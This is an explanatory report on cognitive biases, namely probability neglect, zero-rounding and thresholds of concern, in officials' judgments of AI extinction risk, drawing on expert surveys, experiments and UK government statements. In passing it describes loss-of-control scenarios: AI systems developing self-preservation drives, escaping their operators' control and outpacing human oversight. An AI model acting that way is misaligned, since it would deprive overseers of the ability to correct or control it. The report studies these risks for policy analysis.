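# Probability neglect, availability and worst-case thinking in officials' judgments of AI extinction risk

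## Judging a small or disputed chance of an enormous loss

Some of the people who build or study artificial intelligence (AI) believe that advanced systems could kill all or nearly all humans. In this report, an extinction warning is any such claim by experts, made publicly or privately. Some warnings concern misuse, in which people use AI as a weapon. Others concern loss of control, in which AI systems act outside human direction and people cannot correct them. The warnings reach officials (ministers, legislators, their staff and civil servants), who have to decide how much money, law and attention the danger deserves. No such event has ever happened, so officials have no record of how often it occurs. Psychologists and economists have studied how people judge rare and terrible events for half a century, and have found habits of mind that lead some people to overreact and others to underreact.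 It is harder to establish whether those habits explain what officials do about AI, because nobody knows what the right reaction would be.

### The 2023 statement and the spread of estimates

The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit organisation in San Francisco, published the best-known extinction warning on 30 May 2023. In a single sentence, it declared that reducing the risk of human extinction from AI should be "a global priority" alongside pandemics, nuclear war and other threats to whole societies. The center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists signatories including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Leaders from Meta did not sign.

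The organisers kept the statement short on purpose. According to the preamble, quoted in DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), people find it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks, and a succinct statement might help. The statement contains no probability, date or mechanism, so someone who put the chance of extinction at 1% and someone who put it at 50% could both sign it. That suits a coalition, but it gives a government a priority without a probability, which is one of the quantities it would normally use to set priorities.

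Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, shared the statement the next day and said that his government was "looking very carefully" at it. He gave no number either, and his words are consistent with believing the chance was one in ten thousand or one in five. Sandra Wachter, a professor of technology and regulation at Oxford, however, put the probability "close to zero" in The Independent's *Artificial intelligence warning over human extinction labelled ‘publicity stunt’*.

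The newest expert forecasts come from the Forecasting Research Institute, which regularly surveys AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", people with unusually accurate forecasting records. For *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the institute asked these groups in May and June 2026 about a catastrophe, caused directly by AI, that kills more than a tenth of the world's population within a five-year period. If AI progress is slow, the median expert gives this a 0.08% chance by 2030, 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100. If progress by 2030 is rapid, the figures are 1%, 5% and 10%. The chance of a disaster that quickly kills everyone can only be lower, because these figures also include disasters that would leave more than seven billion survivors.

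*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports a poll, conducted in 2012 and 2013, that asked four groups of experts when highly capable machines would arrive and what risks they would bring. In 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers, of whom 1,321 answered a question about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives their median answer as 5% and their mean as 16.2%, which a minority with very high estimates pulled up. The same paper reports that the median answer among the audience at a Harvard event on the subject was between 40% and 60% before the talks began. As the researchers acknowledge, people who chose to attend such an event are not a random sample.

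Individual experts' estimates cover nearly the whole range from 0 to 100%. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists Hinton at 10–20%, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano at 46% and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy at 99.9%, while Yann LeCun, another prominent AI researcher, regards the probability as effectively zero. Part of the spread comes from wording. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes Bengio as giving 20% for AI that "turns out catastrophic" and Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic, as giving 10–25% for something going "really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization". Neither man was strictly talking about extinction, although people who compile such numbers usually treat both as estimates of extinction risk.

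Experts would still disagree if the questions were better worded. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts, with a response rate of only about 10%, and found two clusters of belief. Some experts see AI as a tool that people can control and switch off, while others expect advanced systems to develop drives of their own, such as self-preservation. The least worried respondents knew least about the theory of AI safety, and the most worried knew slightly less about practical machine learning, so neither group is obviously better informed. Individual experts are also unsure of their own forecasts. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, found that across all their forecasting questions about AI, roughly half of the variation came from disagreement between experts and half from each expert's own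 uncertainty.

### Expected loss

The usual way to combine how likely a harm is with how bad it would be is to multiply the two. The result is the expected loss. If the chance of extinction is 1% and the world holds eight billion people, then

0.01 × 8,000,000,000 = 80,000,000

and the expected loss is 80 million lives. In this example there is no future in which 80 million people die. Either everyone dies or nobody does, and the figure is an average of the two outcomes weighted by their probabilities. It lets an official compare dangers that differ in both likelihood and size. It does nothing to settle the argument among experts, which passes straight through the multiplication: a 10% chance gives 800 million lives, and a chance of one in 10,000 gives 800,000.

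Very different dangers can have the same expected loss. The certain death of 80 million people, a 10% chance of 800 million deaths and a 1% chance of extinction each amount to 80 million expected deaths, but few people would regard them as interchangeable. Extinction would leave nobody to rebuild and would prevent all later generations from existing, and counting only the eight billion people now alive omits these losses.

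Governments rarely decide on this figure alone, and they have some good reasons. Expected loss measures the danger, but a government has to choose between remedies. A licensing law that cut the chance of extinction from 1% to 0.9% would save an expected eight million lives, which would justify almost any price. But the minister who has to defend the law cannot show that it lowered the probability by that much, or at all. Many risk-management frameworks instead set limits on how much risk is tolerable. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* reports that under many of them a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years counts as "intolerable" and would normally trigger mandatory action. An official who follows such a rule has to judge whether the probability exceeds the limit, but does not need to calculate an expected loss.

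There is also a political reason, which is that voters see what a precaution costs but, if it works, don't see the loss it prevented. The essayist Nassim Taleb wrote that prevention "is not easily perceived, measured, or rewarded", and Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and prominent author of extinction warnings, cited the remark in 2008 in *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgement of global risks*.

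### Looking for bias without a correct answer

Calling a reaction biased requires a standard to compare it with. Roy-Stang and Davies (2025), in *Human Biases and Remedies in AI Safety and Alignment Contexts*, use a definition from evolutionary psychology in which a cognitive bias is a reliable, systematic distortion of some part of objective reality. Researchers who study everyday risks can check people's judgments against death records. When Sarah Lichtenstein and colleagues asked people in 1978 how often various causes kill, respondents judged accidents to be as deadly as disease, which in fact killed about 16 times as many people. No such records exist for human extinction. *The AI Risk Spectrum* acknowledges that nobody has access to an "objective" probability, and some critics go further, arguing that the estimates are too unreliable to use at all.

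Expert opinion may be an unreliable substitute. Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues (2024), in *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks*, asked 120 AI experts and 400 registered US voters to give separate ratings for the likelihood and impact of 18 AI risks. Voters gave higher ratings on both. The researchers called it "indeterminate" whether voters were exaggerating, since voters may be reacting to emotive subjects such as terrorism, or experts may be playing down dangers they help to create. In 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute found the opposite gap for a smaller harm. Its median expert saw a 62% chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage, while the public put the chance at 35%. The questions and samples differ too much for a direct comparison, but the two surveys suggest that ordinary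 people do not always fear AI more than experts do.

Even if experts agreed, their estimate could be wrong. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports how 241 language models from 33 developers answered the question from the 2023 survey. The median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers fell between 3.5% and 15.8%, a far narrower range than human experts give. Developers train these models on overlapping text, so the models may agree mainly because they learned from the same sources.

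Even without a correct number, researchers can check whether a person's judgments fit together. The simplest check is to change the stated probability and see whether the reaction changes. Yudkowsky recounts a study by Richard Carson and Robert Mitchell, who varied the risk that people believed they faced from chlorinated drinking water. When the stated risk rose from 0.004 to 2.43 deaths a year per 1,000 people, a factor of about 600, the amount people said they would pay to avoid it rose from $3.78 to $15.23, a factor of four. That difference in scale is odd whatever the right price of safe water is.

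The equivalent with officials would be to tell some legislators that the chance of extinction is 1 in 10 and others that it is 1 in 10,000. If both groups react alike, the probability probably has little effect on their thinking. However, ordering an inquiry is sensible at either probability, so equal support for one would not show whether legislators had considered the probability. A researcher would do better to ask about something that varies by degree, such as the size of a budget or the strictness of a rule. Legislators may also ignore both numbers because they distrust whoever supplied them, which is not the same failing as ignoring probability.

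Another check is whether judgments of related risks are consistent. Eric Johnson and colleagues asked business students who were about to travel to Bangkok what they would pay for insurance against terrorism. On average, one group offered $17.19 to cover the flight home, another offered $13.90 to cover the flights in both directions, and a third offered $7.44 to cover the entire trip. The entire trip includes the flight home, so no probability of terrorism could justify that order. The institute's 2026 forecasts pass a test of this sort. For a scenario of rapid AI progress, the median expert puts the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 10% and of a catastrophe from any cause at 15%.

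Comparisons between separate dangers are looser. The 2023 statement lists AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, and it is fair to ask an official who spends heavily against a 1% chance of a pandemic why they spend nothing on a 1% chance of extinction from AI. The official may have an answer, since pandemics have happened before and public health agencies know some measures that work against them. An unexplained difference in treatment is a reason to suspect bias, but a good explanation can remove that suspicion.

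A researcher can also ask whether an official's concern follows evidence or vividness. Barbara Combs and Paul Slovic counted the deaths reported in two newspapers and compared the tallies with people's errors about causes of death. The errors tracked the selective coverage closely, with correlations of 0.85 and 0.89. For AI, a researcher would want to know whether an official's concern rises after new test results that few people noticed, or only after a film or a frightening speech. Real events seldom separate vividness from evidence. An accident in which an AI system escaped its operators' control would be both, and an official who worried more afterwards might be reasoning well.

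An official could pass every one of these checks and still hold a badly mistaken estimate, since beliefs can be consistent with each other and still be wrong. Failing a check does not show whether the official is too worried or not worried enough. For example, a legislator who reacts identically to a 1 in 10 chance and a 1 in 10,000 chance is either too calm about the larger risk or too alarmed about the smaller one.

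### Bias research and extinction, 2008 to 2025

Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter applied findings from the "heuristics and biases" programme, the experimental study of recurring errors in human judgment, to threats to the whole species. He expected people to underestimate such threats because humanity has no memory of an extinction. He compared people to residents of flood plains, who treat the worst flood they have lived through as the worst that can come. He also thought alarm could be misplaced, because a detailed story about one kind of disaster can attract money that would be better spent on a general defence. He reported an anecdotal impression that people who would never hurt a child discuss the end of humanity calmly, as if it were fiction.

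Yudkowsky extrapolated all of this from evidence largely about students, consumers and professionals in other fields, and he noted that no experimental literature on the psychology of existential risk yet existed. He also warned that someone who knows a long list of biases can find one in any unwelcome argument, and advised critics to show an opponent's factual errors before turning to psychology. That advice also applies to his own side of the dispute. He admitted that he had once given a 90% chance that AI would arrive between 2005 and 2025, a forecast he came to regard as "complete gibberish", and *The AI Risk Spectrum* now lists his estimate of the chance of doom as above 95%.

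Roy-Stang and Davies extended the exercise to AI, discussing biases under twenty headings and considering developers, safety researchers and policymakers. They are more even-handed about whether bias inflates or reduces perceived risk. They argue that repeated headlines about doom may make people think AI is more dangerous than it is, and that repeated assurances from companies may make them think it is less dangerous. Their paper is a literature review, however, and its claims about policymakers are predictions. They also dropped biases for which they found weak evidence or no clear example in AI safety, so each bias on the final list is at least plausible. The list cannot show how often any of them affects a real decision.

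The experiments they propose are more useful for the study of officials. In one, participants would read a headline that puts the risk of extinction from advanced AI this century at either 1 in 10 or 1 in 10,000. Researchers would measure participants' feelings about AI before and after, and could then ask how likely they were to donate to safety research or vote for a particular AI safety policy.

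## Probability neglect: reacting to the outcome and not its likelihood

A person who reacted the same way to a 1 in 10 chance of extinction as to a 1 in 10,000 chance would be showing probability neglect. Cass Sunstein, the American legal scholar who named the habit, wrote in *Probability Neglect* (2002) that when strong emotions are at work, people "tend to focus on the adverse outcome, not on its likelihood".

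Sunstein claims that frightened people give probability too little weight, not that they ignore it altogether. Large differences in probability often change what they do, but by much less than standard economic theory predicts. He calls this "quasi-rational", since it makes little sense to treat a 1% chance of something as nearly equivalent to a 99% chance. People also neglect probability when they hope for a good outcome, which is partly why they buy lottery tickets. Sunstein also counts treating a small risk as if it were zero as a form of probability neglect, which a later section discusses.

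People have trouble with small probabilities even when they are calm. Sunstein cites a study by Howard Kunreuther and colleagues, who asked people what they would pay to insure against various risks. The average answer was about the same for risks of 1 in 100,000, 1 in a million and 1 in 10 million. Most people have no feel for such numbers, particularly when they see only one of them. To show that emotion makes this worse, a researcher has to vary both the probability of the outcome and how emotional it is in the same experiment.

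### The shock and arsenic experiments

In *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks*, Rottenstreich and Hsee (2001) asked some participants to imagine an experiment that might give them a "short, painful, but not dangerous electric shock", and others to imagine one that might cost them $20. The chance of the bad outcome was 1%, 99% or 100%, depending on the participant's group. Everyone then stated how much they would pay to avoid taking part.

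The median payment to avoid the $20 loss was $1 at a 1% chance and $18 at a 99% chance, fairly close to the expected losses of $0.20 and $19.80. The median payment to avoid the shock was $7 at a 1% chance and $10 at a 99% chance. A 99-fold increase in probability multiplied the median payment by 18 for the monetary loss but by only 1.4 for the shock.

Sunstein's own experiment used a more realistic danger, arsenic in drinking water. He asked 83 law students at the University of Chicago for the most they would pay to eliminate a cancer risk from the arsenic, with figures based on a decision then facing the US Environmental Protection Agency. He randomly assigned each student one of four versions of the question. The risk was either 1 in a million or 1 in 100,000, and the cancer was either not described or described as "very gruesome and intensely painful", eating away at the internal organs.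 Students ticked one of seven amounts, from $0 to "$800 or more".

*Dreadful Possibilities, Neglected Probabilities* (Sunstein and Zeckhauser, 2010) reports a repeat of the experiment, run at Harvard Law School in 2008. The table gives the mean payment for each version, with the median in brackets.

| Risk eliminated | Chicago, plain | Chicago, vivid | Harvard, plain | Harvard, vivid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
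| 1 in 1,000,000 | $71.25 ($25) | $132.95 ($100) | $59.21 ($25) | $211 ($200) |
| 1 in 100,000 | $194.44 ($100) | $241.30 ($100) | $241 ($100) | $250 ($100) |

At Chicago, multiplying the risk by ten raised the mean amount students would pay by 173% when the description was plain and by 81% when it was vivid. Sunstein had predicted a smaller increase for the vivid description, but the difference was not statistically significant. His firmer result is that students would pay little more than twice as much for ten times the risk when the plain and vivid versions were pooled. The experiment is therefore better evidence that people respond weakly to differences between small probabilities than that emotion weakens the response further.

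The Harvard figures look more dramatic. With the plain description, students would pay about four times as much to remove the larger risk, and with the vivid one only about 18% more. However, the groups were tiny, one of them having just 13 members. Both experiments also asked about removing the risk completely, and people will pay extra to reach zero. Some students may have been buying certainty, which is worth much the same wherever the risk started. (Sunstein and Zeckhauser give the Chicago medians for the vivid description as $100 and $200, but the original table has $100 for both.)

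Anger can have a similar effect to fear. Peter Sandman and colleagues compared reactions to radiation from nuclear waste, which tends to outrage people, and from radon, a natural gas that seeps into basements and tends not to outrage them. People responded to the nuclear waste the same way whether the risk was 1 in 100,000 or 1 in a million. The researchers estimated that outrage had nearly as much effect as a 4,000-fold difference in risk. Comparisons with everyday risks reduced the effect, although this took a lot of information.

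Probability can also affect people's decisions without much affecting their feelings. Sunstein describes a study in which people named the most they would pay for risky investments. The probability of loss affected the amounts they named but had little effect on how worried they said they were. A minister might likewise sound equally alarmed about a 1% and a 10% chance of extinction but set different budgets for them, so speeches are a poor guide to whether officials neglect probability.

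### Neglect, risk aversion and probability weighting

A risk-averse person will pay more than the expected loss to remove a risk. Sunstein gives the example of a person who pays $100 to remove a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing $900. The expected loss is only 90 cents, but the person may dislike gambling with large sums. Probability neglect would be a plausible explanation if the same person also paid $100 to remove a 1 in 100,000 chance of the same loss. By this standard, spending far more on AI safety than the expected loss seems to justify does not show that an official neglects probability. The official would also have to spend about the same if the probability were much lower.

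Expected loss depends on the probability of an outcome and its size, and people can be insensitive to either. An annual death risk of 1 in 100,000 will probably kill nobody in a village of 100 people, but it will kill about 2,000 a year in a country of 200 million. People who miss that difference are neglecting the number of victims. They would tend to react too weakly to a small chance of extinction, because eight billion deaths would move them little more than a few thousand would. Probability neglect would tend to make people react too strongly to the same small chance. An official could have both habits, and they might offset each other enough to produce a policy that looks sensible.

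Probability weighting is closer to neglect, and it has an exact mathematical form. It belongs to prospect theory, the best-known account of how people actually make risky choices. Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, recruited 25 graduate students from Berkeley and Stanford for three one-hour sessions. A computer showed the students gambles, such as a 10% chance of losing $50, and asked whether they preferred each gamble or a series of certain amounts. From the choices, the researchers worked out how much influence each probability had. For losses they used the formula

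w(p) = p^δ / (p^δ + (1 − p)^δ)^(1/δ)

where p is the stated probability and w(p) is the weight it receives. The parameter δ controls how bent the curve is. If δ were 1, every probability would get a weight equal to itself. The median student's δ was 0.69, which gives the following weight for a 1% chance:

0.01^0.69 ≈ 0.0417 and 0.99^0.69 ≈ 0.9931

w(0.01) ≈ 0.0417 / (0.0417 + 0.9931)^1.449 ≈ 0.0417 / 1.051 ≈ 0.040

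A 1% chance of a loss therefore influences people about as much as a 4% chance should. By the same formula, a 10% chance gets a weight of about 17% and a 99% chance about 94.5%. People overweight small probabilities and underweight large ones, but a higher probability always counts for more. Someone who followed this formula would give a 10% chance of extinction about four times the weight of a 1% chance, rather than the ten times that strict proportion would require.

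The figure of 4% is an extrapolation, because Tversky and Kahneman claimed a good fit only for probabilities between 5% and 95%. Their students' answers at 1% were a little lower. The median student treated a 1% chance of losing $400 as equivalent to a certain loss of $14, or 3.5% of the stake, and a 1% chance of losing $200 as equivalent to a certain loss of $3, or 1.5%.

Probability neglect flattens the curve much further. If payments are proportional to weights, the formula implies that people should pay about 24 times as much to avoid a 99% chance of a loss as to avoid a 1% chance. Rottenstreich and Hsee found a ratio of 18 for the cash penalty, which is fairly close, but 1.4 for the shock. If the 99% chance of a shock keeps its weight of 94.5%, the payments imply a weight of about 66% for the 1% chance. This calculation is rough because it compares median answers from different people,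 but 66% is far above the formula's 4%. Complete neglect would make the curve a horizontal line, with the same weight for every probability between zero and certainty.

Prospect theory in its usual form cannot explain this result, because it gives a 1% chance the same weight whatever the outcome. *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks* argues instead that the weighting curve bends more sharply for outcomes that arouse strong feelings. It reports the same pattern with prizes. People preferred an unexciting prize to an exciting one when either was certain, but preferred the exciting one when the chance of winning was low.

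It is unclear which curve applies to extinction, which is about as bad an outcome as there is but may not arouse much feeling. Yudkowsky had the impression that people discuss the end of humanity quite calmly. If he is right, many officials may lack the strong emotion that Sunstein's account requires.

### From frightened voters to excessive law

Sunstein's main interest was in legislation. His argument has four steps:

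1. When people can easily picture a frightening outcome, its probability has little effect on how strongly they react.
2. Frightened people ask the government to protect them, and groups with something to gain encourage them by stressing the worst case.
3. Elected officials have strong incentives to provide the protection that voters ask for.
4. The resulting laws follow the fear, so the public pays heavily to prevent harms that would almost certainly never have happened.

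Voters' probability neglect can shape the law even when officials don't share it. A minister who calculated every risk perfectly might still pass a wasteful law because voters demanded it. This makes the argument hard to test on ministers' behaviour, since a biased minister and one responding to voters would support the same bill.

Sunstein offers several American examples. In the summer of 2001, the media gave enormous attention to shark attacks and new regulations followed, although there was no reliable evidence that attacks had increased. That autumn, letters containing anthrax killed four people, by his count, and made about a dozen others ill, and the government spent huge sums in response. But Sunstein concedes that officials did not know how likely further anthrax attacks were, and that extensive precautions may have been justified. He also admits that he cannot rigorously show that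 probability neglect caused any of these laws, because lobbying or an inflated estimate of the probability could also have produced them.

Sunstein would give specialists a larger role and require agencies to compare costs with benefits. American courts had already moved in this direction. In a 1980 case about workplace chemicals, the Supreme Court suggested that a 1 in a billion chance of cancer would be too small to regulate, while 1 in 1,000 might well be significant. To apply such a rule, an agency needs a probability estimate it can defend. For AI extinction, an agency could justify strict regulation or none at all, depending on which experts it believed. When nobody can assign a probability, however, Sunstein thinks it may be reasonable to focus on the worst outcome, an argument covered further in the discussion of worst-case reasoning.

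Critics can also question whether findings from student experiments apply to government officials. The participants said what they would hypothetically pay for their own safety, whereas a minister spends public money and has advisers. Sunstein acknowledges that it was unclear whether people neglect small differences in probability when they make real choices. Riskier jobs tend to pay more, and car prices vary with the chance of a serious accident, so market prices seem to reflect differences that people in surveys miss.

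In reply, Sunstein can point to lotteries, where people spend real money on minute chances of winning. *A shocking experiment* reports a study that used real, painful shocks instead of imagined ones and still found probability weighting. Both replies show that the distortions are not confined to hypothetical questions, although weighting is much milder than neglect. They are weaker evidence about government, because Sunstein expects people to pay more attention to probability when they can see what they lose by ignoring it. Finance ministries exist largely to make other departments see costs, and a later section considers whether that is enough to protect officials from the bias.

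A different objection is that fear is harmful even when the danger is tiny. People who are afraid to fly may drive instead, which is more dangerous, or miss the trip altogether. A precaution that only calms people may therefore be worth paying for. Sunstein largely accepts this, provided that the precaution is cheap and that information has failed to reassure people. Sunstein and Zeckhauser compare airport screening to the sound of police horses' hooves, which may reassure the public more than a squad car does, even if the car catches more criminals. But reducing fear is then one benefit to weigh among others. Sunstein also warns that regulation can increase fear by suggesting that the danger is real, so a government that set up a unit on AI extinction risk mainly to calm voters might alarm them instead.

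A harder objection to answer concerns values. Some scholars argue that the public has a "rival rationality", because experts mostly count deaths while ordinary people also care whether a risk is voluntary, controllable and fairly shared. Sunstein accepts that this is partly true but doubts that it explains most disagreements between experts and the public. Often the experts simply know more about the facts, such as how rare shark attacks are.

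The arsenic experiment gives him some support. He assigned students at random, so the groups should have had similar values, and a change of wording still seemed to alter what they would pay. The comparison between nuclear waste and radon is much weaker evidence, because people can reasonably resent a risk that companies and governments impose on them more than radon that occurs naturally under their house.

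Advanced AI resembles nuclear waste in this respect. When Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic in September 2026, he accused companies racing to build superintelligence of "gambling with our lives". He objected partly to the size of the danger and partly to who had chosen to take the risk. A legislator who believes that no company may expose everyone to a risk of extinction without their consent could want the same law whether that risk was 1% or 10%. This position would follow from a moral principle the legislator could state and defend, even though it would look like probability neglect.

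### The UK exchange of 9 September 2026

On 9 September 2026 Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, responded to Coxon's resignation with an unusually direct warning on social media. He wrote that he and his colleagues earnestly believed AI could kill all humans, and that he put the chance at more than 10% within the next decade. Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, took questions in the House of Commons that day.

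LBC's *PM acknowledges AI ‘risks’* reports that Ed Davey, the Liberal Democrat leader, asked Burnham about a different matter, a newspaper story that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the government's AI Security Institute. Burnham agreed that AI "poses risks to our national security" and said it could also help keep the country safer. He added that giving the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, a seat at the Cabinet table had improved discussion of AI within government. A Cabinet Office spokesperson praised the institute's funding, mentioned its recent test of an OpenAI model and promised that decisions would be "grounded in the evidence". Neither Burnham nor the spokesperson mentioned the 10% in the remarks LBC reported.

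This fits probability neglect up to a point. The government acknowledged a danger and listed what it was doing, and nothing in its answers suggests that it would do more if the probability were 50%, or less if it were 0.1%. Sunstein and Zeckhauser observe that public figures often describe tragic outcomes and rarely quote probabilities. But Burnham didn't describe the outcome either. "Risks to our national security" could refer to a cyberattack, and his answer shows little of the strong emotion in Sunstein's definition. If he was neglecting anything, he was closer to overlooking the risk of extinction than to panicking about it.

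Ordinary caution explains the answers at least as well. Davey had not asked about the figure. A prime minister who repeats one researcher's estimate lends it the government's authority, and one who rejects it will have to offer a better one. Burnham may also have had good reason to think that Hubinger's number was too high. Even assuming rapid AI progress, the Forecasting Research Institute's median expert gave only a 5% chance of an AI catastrophe killing a tenth of humanity by 2050. An official who knew this might leave out the 10% because he had considered how likely the outcome was.

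Darren Jones, a former Cabinet Office minister, came closer to probability neglect. In a letter to Burnham and the heads of two international organisations, he called for a treaty on superintelligence. He noted that opinions ranged from the end of humanity to "marketing hype", then wrote, "Either way, governments must now step in." On its face, that recommendation does not depend on the probability. But Jones may have thought a treaty would be worth having at any plausible probability. He also said it should not ban innovation or scientific work, which suggests that he had considered the downsides.

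On 20 May 2026 an MP asked Narayan, then a junior minister, about existential risks "on a par with nuclear or biological threats", according to Westminster Brief. The recorded question gave no probability. Apparently in reply, Narayan pointed to existing regulations, new powers over chatbots and the AI Security Institute, according to Parallel Parliament's *Oral Answers to Questions Debate* (2026). The government gave much the same kind of answer in September, on the day of a warning that put the chance above 10%. This comparison is weak evidence, because the speakers and questions differed and nobody in the reported September exchange put Hubinger's figure to Burnham.

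Burnham's position had changed by 30 November, when he appeared before the Liaison Committee, a group of senior MPs. According to LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause ‘significant harm’ without new rules*, he read out parts of a letter from the AI Security Institute. The institute was "highly uncertain", but believed that AI capabilities "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them". The passages he read gave no probability. Burnham announced a new Cabinet committee on AI and said he wanted AI safety at the top of the agenda when Britain led the G20 group of large economies in 2027.

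WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* reports that Burnham also told the MPs that AI able to build better models without human involvement "has come a lot closer in recent months". That is a judgment about likelihood, expressed in words instead of numbers, and his policy changed along with it. This counts against the idea that he was indifferent to how likely the danger was. The cause of the change is hard to identify, however, because a cyberattack that Burnham described as AI-enabled had just hit the Department for Work and Pensions. In The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*, the commentator Tom Ough credits both the attack and the letter with getting Burnham "truly exercised" about AI.

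Officials' private questions would be more revealing than their statements in the Commons. Sunstein cites a study in which people making hypothetical management decisions rarely asked about probabilities. Before the committee hearing, Burnham spoke to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind. According to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, he asked what they were seeing in their research, how concerned they were about the pace of progress and what governments should do. Notes of those calls might show whether he also asked how likely humans were to lose control, and whether the answer affected his plans.

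The clearest evidence would be how officials respond when the estimate changes. Suppose the AI Security Institute privately told ministers that the chance of extinction was 10%, and later cut its estimate to 0.1% because of new research. Cautious officials might never mention either figure in public, but they would drop or weaken the most expensive precautions if they could do so without political embarrassment. Officials who neglected probability would keep those precautions, and if Sunstein is right about emotion, they would be especially likely to do so when their briefing described in detail how everyone would die.

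## Treating a small chance as no chance

People also make the opposite error of treating a small chance of disaster as no chance at all. Sunstein counts this as probability neglect too. In government it leads to inaction instead of panic, because officials who think a disaster cannot happen see no reason to take precautions against it.

### Rounding to zero

In 1979, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published the first version of prospect theory, which describes one way people come to treat a small chance as no chance. In the theory, people facing a risky choice first edit the options into a simpler form and then evaluate what remains. Editing includes rounding, so a 49% chance of winning 101 becomes an even chance of winning 100. People may also discard an extremely unlikely outcome altogether.

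This editing happens before the probability weighting described in the previous section, so weighting can inflate a small chance only if the person has not already discarded the outcome. Kahneman and Tversky thought people either ignore very unlikely events or give them too much weight, but they gave no fixed cut-off for discarding an outcome, so their theory cannot predict which a particular minister will do.

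The choice of figure may affect whether officials treat a small chance as no chance. The Forecasting Research Institute's slow-progress forecasts rise from 0.08% by 2030 to 2% by 2100. A minister who saw only the 2030 figure could easily round it to zero, which would be harder to do with the 2100 figure.

### The threshold of concern

Insurance experiments point to a similar cut-off, the threshold of concern, below which a person treats the probability of a risk as zero. Slovic, Fischhoff and colleagues (1977) proposed it in *Preference for Insuring against Probable Small Losses* to explain a result that surprised economists.

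Participants imagined drawing a ball from each of several urns, and lost points if the ball was blue. One urn held 1 blue ball and 999 red ones, and drawing the blue ball lost the participant 1,000 points. Another held 250 blue balls and 750 red ones, and drawing a blue ball lost 4 points. For every urn, the expected loss was 1 point and the insurance premium was also 1 point. Participants preferred to insure against the small, likely losses, although someone who dislikes risk should first insure against the loss of 1,000 points, which would hurt most.

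A threshold would explain this, but the researchers also discussed the possibility that each additional point lost hurts less than the one before. Losing 1,000 points would then feel much less than 250 times as bad as losing 4, and the rare loss would not seem worth insuring against. An official with a threshold would start to worry about extinction if its probability rose far enough, while an official who neglected the number of victims would underreact at any probability.

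The experiments belonged to a larger project on why Americans did not insure their homes against natural disasters. Few people had bought flood insurance, even though the federal government heavily subsidised it. Howard Kunreuther's team interviewed 2,000 homeowners in flood-prone areas, half of them insured, and 1,000 more in earthquake areas (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1985). *Behavioral Decision Theory Perspectives on Protective Behavior* reports that most of those interviewed did not expect the government to rescue them after a disaster, and most seemed never to have considered how they would recover. Many were also badly informed about the available insurance and the chance of damage, which would keep people from buying insurance even if they had no threshold.

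Participants in both the survey and the laboratory said they were not inclined to worry about unlikely hazards. According to the 1985 paper, this is understandable, because people have only "a finite reservoir of concern" and could not function if they worried about every remote danger. Ministers face far more potential disasters than homeowners do, so they may have even more need of a probability below which they ignore a hazard.

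Later experiments cast doubt on the urn result. Theil (2000), in *To Insure or not to Insure?*, reviewed several with conflicting results and ran his own with 118 students in Vienna. He used money instead of points, and described risks as losses per thousand instead of balls in urns. He found that 59.8% of students bought insurance against a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing 100,000, but only 28.2% bought it against a 1 in 4 chance of losing 400. Theil concluded that the original preference was an artefact of the experiment's design. His result does not rule out thresholds, since about 40% of his students declined to insure against the rarest loss. But the insurance cost exactly the expected loss, so declining it was not obviously a mistake.

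An average response to a small risk can hide a split between people who ignore it and people who give it too much weight. McClelland and Schulze (1993) had participants bid for insurance with real money at stake. In their first experiment, the potential loss was $4 and its probability ranged from 1% to 90%. Average bids were close to the expected loss except at 1%, where some people bid nothing and others bid far more than the 4 cents the insurance was worth. The same split appeared when the probability stayed at 1% and the loss rose to $40, and it persisted through 50 rounds of experience. If legislators behave the same way, a parliament's average concern about AI could be moderate even though hardly any of its members are moderately concerned.

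Ignoring a rare danger may also be a sensible way to save effort. Kunreuther and Pauly (2004), in *Neglecting Disaster*, assume that people weigh costs and benefits properly but must spend time or money to find out how likely a rare event is. If they expect the search to be worth less than the time or money it takes, they skip it and act as though they ignored any risk below some threshold probability. This plausibly describes a backbench legislator who has no staff working on AI. It is less plausible for a whole government, which can pay a few specialists to investigate on everyone's behalf. For AI extinction, however, even a thorough search will not produce an agreed probability.

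One way to test a threshold is to describe the same risk over a longer period. A "100-year flood" has a 1% chance of happening in any year and a 22% chance of happening at least once in 25 years. The 1985 paper makes a similar calculation for car travel. A fatal accident occurs about once in every 3.5 million trips, so leaving a seat belt off for one trip seems harmless. Over 50 years and 40,000 trips, the chance of being killed is about 1%, and the chance of at least one disabling injury is 33%. Participants who considered the lifetime figures were more favourable to seat belts than those who considered a single trip, although the danger was the same.

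Legislators could take the same test. A constant 1 in 1,000 annual chance of an AI catastrophe adds up to about a 5% chance over 50 years. If legislators' support for a safety law rose sharply when they saw the 50-year figure, they were probably rounding the annual one down to zero. The Forecasting Research Institute's figures are less suitable for this test, because they presumably rise between 2030 and 2100 partly because forecasters expect AI to become more dangerous.

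### Learning from experience

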